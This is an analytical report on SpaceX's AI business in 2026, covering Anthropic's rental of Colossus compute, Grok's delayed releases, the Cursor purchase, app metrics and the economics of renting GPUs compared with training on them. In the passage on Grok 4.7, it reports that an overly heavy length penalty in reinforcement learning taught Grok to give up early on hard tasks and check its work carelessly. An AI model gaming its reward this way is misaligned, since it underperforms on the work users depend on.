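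Investors reacted much less to the news that Customer B was Anthropic. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that SpaceX's shares fell 0.9% on 29 October, the day Bloomberg identified the customer, and another 1.7% in after-hours trading. The news was hardly a surprise, because both companies' filings had already pointed to it.

### How Cathie Wood's forecast turned out

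Wood was right to expect more rent than most people did, but her estimate of $5 billion to $6 billion a year or more was still much too low. Customer B paid about that much in the third quarter alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies had announced only the lease of Colossus 1 when she was writing. Dividing the original $15 billion a year between the two sites according to the market prices of their chips that spring gives about $8 billion for Colossus 1. That is still a third more than the top of her range, although she did write "or more".

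She did not say when the profit would come, but the AI segment reported one in the second quarterly report after the lease. It had lost $2.47 billion in the last quarter before the lease. The second quarter of 2026 was too early to judge her forecast, because Anthropic was paying a reduced fee and had been a tenant for less than two months.

Wood was right that the segment would make a profit, but its operating profit of $431 million so far falls short of the "significant profitability" she had forecast. It is less than 6% of the segment's revenue, and interest or a shorter life for the chips could eliminate it. The nine-month loss of $3.3 billion is also more than half of what the segment lost in all of 2025. The fourth quarter should be much better, because most of the new rent begins then.

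The rent clearly caused the improvement. Without the $5.5 billion to $6.4 billion that tenants paid in the third quarter, the segment would have lost at least $5 billion, minus whatever it saved on electricity and repairs. SpaceX would still have recorded depreciation on most of the GPUs because it owned them. Grok, X and Cursor together were far from profitable.

But the segment would also have lost money if Wood had been right about the rent. At $5.5 billion a year, Anthropic would have paid about $1.4 billion in the third quarter instead of $5.03 billion, and the segment would have lost around $3 billion. Her prediction of a profit came true because the price was much higher than she expected and Anthropic rented far more GPUs.

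Wood later claimed that Anthropic's payments would recover half of the roughly $30 billion cost of both sites within a year. That also looks likely to come true in cash terms. Anthropic had paid about $6.5 billion by the end of September, and if it stays until May 2027, it will have paid at least $25 billion in its first year. But those payments cover more GPUs than Wood was counting, and SpaceX has spent tens of billions of dollars on new capacity since then.

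SpaceX's reports do not show whether Colossus 1 itself makes a profit, because the company does not publish results for individual sites. A rough estimate is possible from the site's $8 billion share of the rent and the costs used to test Wood's forecast. For one quarter, in billions of dollars:

rent − running costs − depreciation = 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3

If the chips last only three years, Colossus 1's profit is still about $1.0 billion. The site probably earned more than twice as much as the whole AI segment, because Grok's research costs and the segment's other expenses used up the rest. Even at ordinary market rents of about $1.3 billion a quarter, it would have made around $0.6 billion.

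Wood was probably right about Colossus 1, and more clearly so than about xAI as a whole. It is less certain that the site will earn back its full cost. If Anthropic left at its first opportunity in early April 2027, it would have paid just under $7 billion for the site by this measure. Epoch AI estimated that the site cost $12.9 billion to build, and its oldest chips would by then be more than two and a half years old.

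## June to December 2026: what became of Grok

xAI released three new versions of Grok between July and September 2026, then none in October or November. The August version drew level with one of OpenAI's leading models on an AI index. By November, Musk was conceding that even the next version, Grok 4.8, was weaker than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 5, already in training when SpaceX filed its prospectus, was still not out in early December.

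In May, Ethan Mollick doubted that Grok would remain a frontier model, and Krietzberg suggested that xAI might be "waving the white flag". Grok was no longer a frontier model at the end of the year, as Mollick had suspected, but the known causes of its delays have little to do with the lease.

### The new versions

| Version | Status in early December | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Released in July | 1.5 trillion |
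| Grok 4.6 | Released on 12 August | – |
| Grok 4.7 | Released on 21 September | More than Grok 4.6 |
| Grok 4.8 | In limited testing | 2.5 trillion |
| Grok 5 | In training | 6 or 10 trillion |

On 28 June, Musk announced that SpaceX and Tesla were testing Grok 4.5. He wrote that its early results were close to Claude Opus's and perhaps better. He also promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026).

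The monthly releases lasted until September. Musk had been teasing Grok 4.7 since late July, as BriefTea's *Grok 4.7 lands after two months of Musk teasing* noted. He promised it for 12 September, but it came out nine days late. The problem was in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. Developers often deduct points for long answers to discourage rambling. xAI had probably made this penalty too heavy, so Grok learned to give up early on hard tasks and to check its work carelessly, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

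Grok 4.8 fell further behind schedule. In mid-September, Musk said it would start reinforcement learning that week. On 10 November, he said it had started, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He blamed the delay partly on a rewrite of xAI's software. The company had replaced JAX, a Google library for programming neural networks, and SGLang, an open-source program for running finished models, with its own code in C and C++, which gives engineers closer control of the hardware but takes longer to write. The rewrite took six to eight months, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and the Starship rocket, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

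xAI had good reason to do this, since it had been getting only about 11% of the potential out of its GPUs. But the new software hasn't yet produced a model that the public can use. In mid-November, Musk spoke of a limited release to some users of Grok Bot, xAI's office assistant, followed by another week or two of polishing. That time has also passed. A rumour that Grok 4.8 would come out on 9 December rests on a faint "9" in the corner of a teaser image, as Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, explained.

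Grok 5 is later still. At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4, and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. He gave it a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In April, he said Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not specify which would become Grok 5. In August, he said xAI would train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years to make it the world's best AI engineer.

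The computing power needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it uses for each token. If Grok 5 uses the same fraction of its parameters per token as Grok 4.5, it will need four times as much computing per token with 6 trillion parameters, and almost seven times as much with 10 trillion.

### Grok against its competitors

Grok did better over the summer than many people had expected in May. iClarified reported in *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026) that Grok 4.6 matched an OpenAI model and that its price for developers started at $2 per million input tokens. According to Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026), xAI also claimed that the model was as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. So three months after the lease, xAI could still produce a model close to the frontier.

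The evidence since then is thinner and less favourable. xAI presented Grok 4.7 as better at long coding and office tasks, and reported that its score on the company's own electrical engineering test had risen from 53% to 64%. Grok 4.8 had no published benchmark results by the end of November, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026).

On 10 November, an X user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He replied "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. Musk rarely undersells his products, so his assessment is probably accurate. The version of Grok that customers could use was older than 4.8.

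He added that Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months. That claim deserves more caution, because in June he had made a similar one for Grok 4.5, which he later described as cheaper but weaker than the alternatives. Anthropic is also likely to improve its own models before February. 新智元 mentions unconfirmed samples from a successor to Opus 5.5 already circulating in early December.

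Mollick argued in May that a lab trying to stay on the frontier does not give up computing power. Musk has blamed the delays on a mistake in reinforcement learning and a slow rewrite of the software, and more GPUs would have fixed neither. He would be reluctant to blame the lease, but xAI was inefficient and behind schedule before it had any tenants. Grok 5 had missed its first deadline by the end of March.

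### Cursor

xAI's biggest attempt to catch up was the purchase of the coding start-up Cursor. Coding was an obvious priority, because programmers accounted for much of the demand that had overwhelmed Anthropic.

Under the April agreement, SpaceX supplied Cursor with GPUs and the two companies worked on models together. SpaceX could also buy Cursor for $60 billion, but would owe Cursor $10 billion if it gave up that option. SpaceX closed the purchase in August, according to The Information. The $60 billion price equals about 19 months of the rent that Anthropic is due to pay from December.

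Cursor's data was a large part of the attraction. Labs can already train models on huge amounts of public code, but most of it shows only the finished program. A coding assistant can record how programmers write a program, including what they asked for, what the model proposed, and whether they kept, corrected or deleted the proposal. A lab can train a model to imitate the exchanges that went well. It can also use the programmers' decisions as a reinforcement learning reward, which is hard to get from public code.

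Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported that Grok 4.5 was the first model xAI trained with Cursor. xAI added Cursor's data in a supplementary stage after the model's main training.

The first results were modest. Musk told Tesla's engineers to use Grok 4.5 because they kept choosing Claude when they had a choice, according to Electrek, a news site that covers Tesla. Electrek accepted that Grok was cheaper but objected that Musk was not letting engineers decide whether the saving was worth it. The engineers' preference is useful evidence because they work for Musk and had good reason to give Grok a chance. But they were judging the first version with Cursor's data, and xAI has had much longer to use that data in Grok 4.8 and Grok 5.

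The April option was evidence that xAI still wanted to compete on models, and the purchase is even stronger evidence. Cursor also brought its own paying customers, so SpaceX may recover some of the money even if Grok never becomes programmers' preferred model.

### App use in August

Grok's app gained users in August for the first time in months, but people spent less time in it. Apptopia's September brief gives these changes from July to August in the United States:

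| | Grok | All leading chatbot apps |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | +16.6%, to 1.9 million | +1.4% |
| Daily users | +1.9% | −3.9% |
| Time per user | −13.5% | +6.8% (without Grok) |

Downloads had not risen since January, nor daily users since February. Apptopia credited the release of Grok 4.6. Because the market shrank that month, Grok's share of daily users grew by about 6%:

1.019 ÷ 0.961 = 1.06

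Total time in the app still fell by about 12%:

1.019 × 0.865 = 0.88

New users can explain only a little of the fall in time per user. They often spend less time in an app than established users, but even if the additional 1.9% had spent none, time per user would have dropped by only about 2%. Some of Grok's heaviest users must have left or cut back. Average time in Grok also fell for the third month in a row among those Apptopia calls "Power Users", the tenth of users who spend the most time in an app. They still spent longer in Grok than their counterparts did in Claude or ChatGPT.

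Claude's daily users also fell in August, by 7%, and its downloads fell by 10.9%, to 3.2 million. Slightly more Claude users tried Grok after the new release than before it, but there was no similar increase among ChatGPT users.

SpaceX listed greater adoption of Grok among the reasons its AI revenue grew in the third quarter. The rise in downloads and daily users gives that claim some support, and the fall in time per user doesn't contradict it. The app data cover only one month of the quarter and one country, and they leave out Grok's use inside X and by developers. If Grok Bot or business customers brought in the growth, the app data would hardly show it. But "adoption" is vague, and SpaceX did not give a figure for Grok's revenue.

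### "Sell compute because we can't compete"

On 23 November, The New York Times reported on Musk's frustration with his AI engineers, based on internal messages and interviews with three people familiar with the matter. According to the report, Musk had briefly renamed a group chat with hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August, a detail that spread quickly. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the report, gives the name in English, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) also describes the renaming correctly.

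*'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented the name as a deliberate warning from Musk that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing AI. Udinmwen also reported that Musk had threatened to fire engineers who wasted GPUs, because Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same capacity.

Musk did make the threat, but he gave a different reason. According to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (IT之家 and Faisal, 2026), he told staff that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was failing to compete could lose their job, and that he would regard such waste as a betrayal of the team. In August, Google had not yet started paying its full fee. The chat's name reads more like a taunt to make engineers work harder than an announcement of a new strategy.

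The remark was still surprising, because that same month xAI publicly compared Grok 4.6 with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk also shared figures in the chat showing that xAI was behind, and made some engineers explain every week why they needed their GPUs.

Musk also told staff to judge their work more by revenue per chip than by benchmark scores. He said companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) also describes this pressure to raise revenue per GPU. Musk evidently didn't regard renting as the company's purpose, since he spoke of it as an outcome for labs that fail.

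xAI then cut projects that did not help Grok catch up. In September it closed its AI companions, animated characters that talked with users, including one called Ani that would undress on request. In the autumn it moved Tesla engineers off Digital Optimus, a joint project to train Grok as an office worker. The early work had included getting Grok to play the video games Diablo and League of Legends, and the team had not met Musk's expectations. The engineers went to work on Grok's core model and its coding.

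In November, xAI laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, as The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* first reported. Michael Nicolls, who runs the AI group, explained in a memo that he was aligning the group's resources with its main business priorities. He also told staff several times that month that they were behind Anthropic. xAI did not shut Grok Imagine down, but kept only a skeleton crew to maintain it.

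This was an abrupt change. In late June, a reporter for The Information still described xAI as "doubling down" on images and video, in the episode *Meta Is Building a Prediction Markets App* (2026). Grok's image tools had brought in many new users in January, along with a scandal and several investigations. Generating video takes far more computing power than answering a question in text, so the cuts free up GPUs for coding and the main model, the areas where Anthropic earns its money. The cuts suggest that xAI was narrowing its effort to compete, although they also remove one of the few things Grok was well known for.

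### How much computing power xAI kept

xAI used less than half of Colossus 1's computing power in 2025, according to the Times report, and several executives urged Musk to rent out the rest to recover some of the cost. He refused until Anthropic asked in April 2026. This supports the view that xAI had spare computing power well before Grok's downloads fell.

By the end of September, SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts running, and it was aiming for 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to Faisal. It does not publish xAI's share. The rental contracts allow a rough estimate, in gigawatts, if newer GPUs run at about 480 to the megawatt and customers whose GPU numbers are not public pay the same price per GPU as Google:

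| | End of September | End of December, if SpaceX meets its target |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.7 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Google | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reflection AI | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Unnamed customers | – | 0.3–0.6 |
| Left for xAI | about 0.8 | 0.7–1.4 |

The range for unnamed customers is wide because one of the two unnamed contracts may be part of Anthropic's expansion. On these figures, xAI kept about 45% of the computing power in September and would keep between a quarter and a half in December.

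Before the lease, xAI had all of SpaceX's one gigawatt of computing capacity. It therefore had somewhat less in September than in March, but nearly all of it was in newer chips that work well together, and its software was improving. By this estimate, xAI still has one of the larger collections of GPUs in the industry, so a shortage of hardware is not an obvious reason for Grok's position.

xAI cannot use all of this for training. The remainder also has to answer Grok's users, run X and serve Cursor's customers, and some of it may be new equipment that is not yet ready. In August, Musk guessed that training Grok would take "maybe 10%" of new capacity. SpaceX plans to add between 1.1 and 1.6 gigawatts in the second half of the year, so training would get only 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts of that.

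At a conference in November, Musk said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, several times the total capacity SpaceX had running.

### Rent as a cost of training

When Colossus 1 had spare GPUs and no tenant, an extra experiment cost xAI little more than the electricity. Now that customers are waiting, SpaceX gives up rent on every GPU it uses to train Grok. This lost rent is an opportunity cost, which doesn't appear in the accounts but is much larger than the costs that do.

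Suppose xAI trains a model for 30 days on 100,000 of its newest GPUs, which Google rents at $11.46 an hour:

100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million GPU-hours

72 million × $11.46 = $825 million in lost rent

If the equipment costs $40 million per megawatt and lasts 5.5 years, depreciation and electricity for those 30 days come to about $140 million. SpaceX has to pay these costs whether it trains a model or rents out the chips, so it gives up the full $825 million in rent if it trains. Even at April's spot price of $4.95 an hour for a B200, the lost rent would be about $360 million.

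Inefficient software is extremely expensive when xAI could rent out the GPUs it trains on. A run that takes 30 days at 40% utilization forgoes $825 million in rent. At the 11% that xAI reportedly managed before the lease, the same run would take about 109 days and forgo $3 billion. Musk's weekly demands that engineers justify their GPUs make more sense given these costs, as does the decision to spend more than six months rewriting the software.

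Using GPUs for Grok costs SpaceX rent only if a customer would otherwise have leased them. SpaceX may not find a customer at Google's price for every GPU it could take away from Grok, especially if the GPUs are free for only a few weeks between training runs. So far, though, it has found customers for large blocks of new capacity within weeks.

Answering Grok's users also takes computing power that xAI could rent out. Grok, X subscriptions and data licensing together earned about $0.6 billion in the second quarter, a rate of $2.4 billion a year. Even if only 0.2 gigawatts of xAI's computing power served those customers, they would bring in $12 billion per gigawatt a year, while Google pays about $48 billion. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, thought that SpaceX could earn more in the short term from renting out its servers than from running its own AI products on them, because Grok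 was not a leading model.

A better Grok would narrow the gap between what SpaceX earns from its own model and what it earns from rent, and a successful model can keep earning money long after its training ends. Those are the reasons to finish Grok 5. But ARK's analysts estimated in May that a lab with plenty of customers earns about $30 billion a year per gigawatt from its own models, which is less than Google pays in rent. Until GPU rents fall, even a popular Grok might earn SpaceX less than renting out the same computing power.
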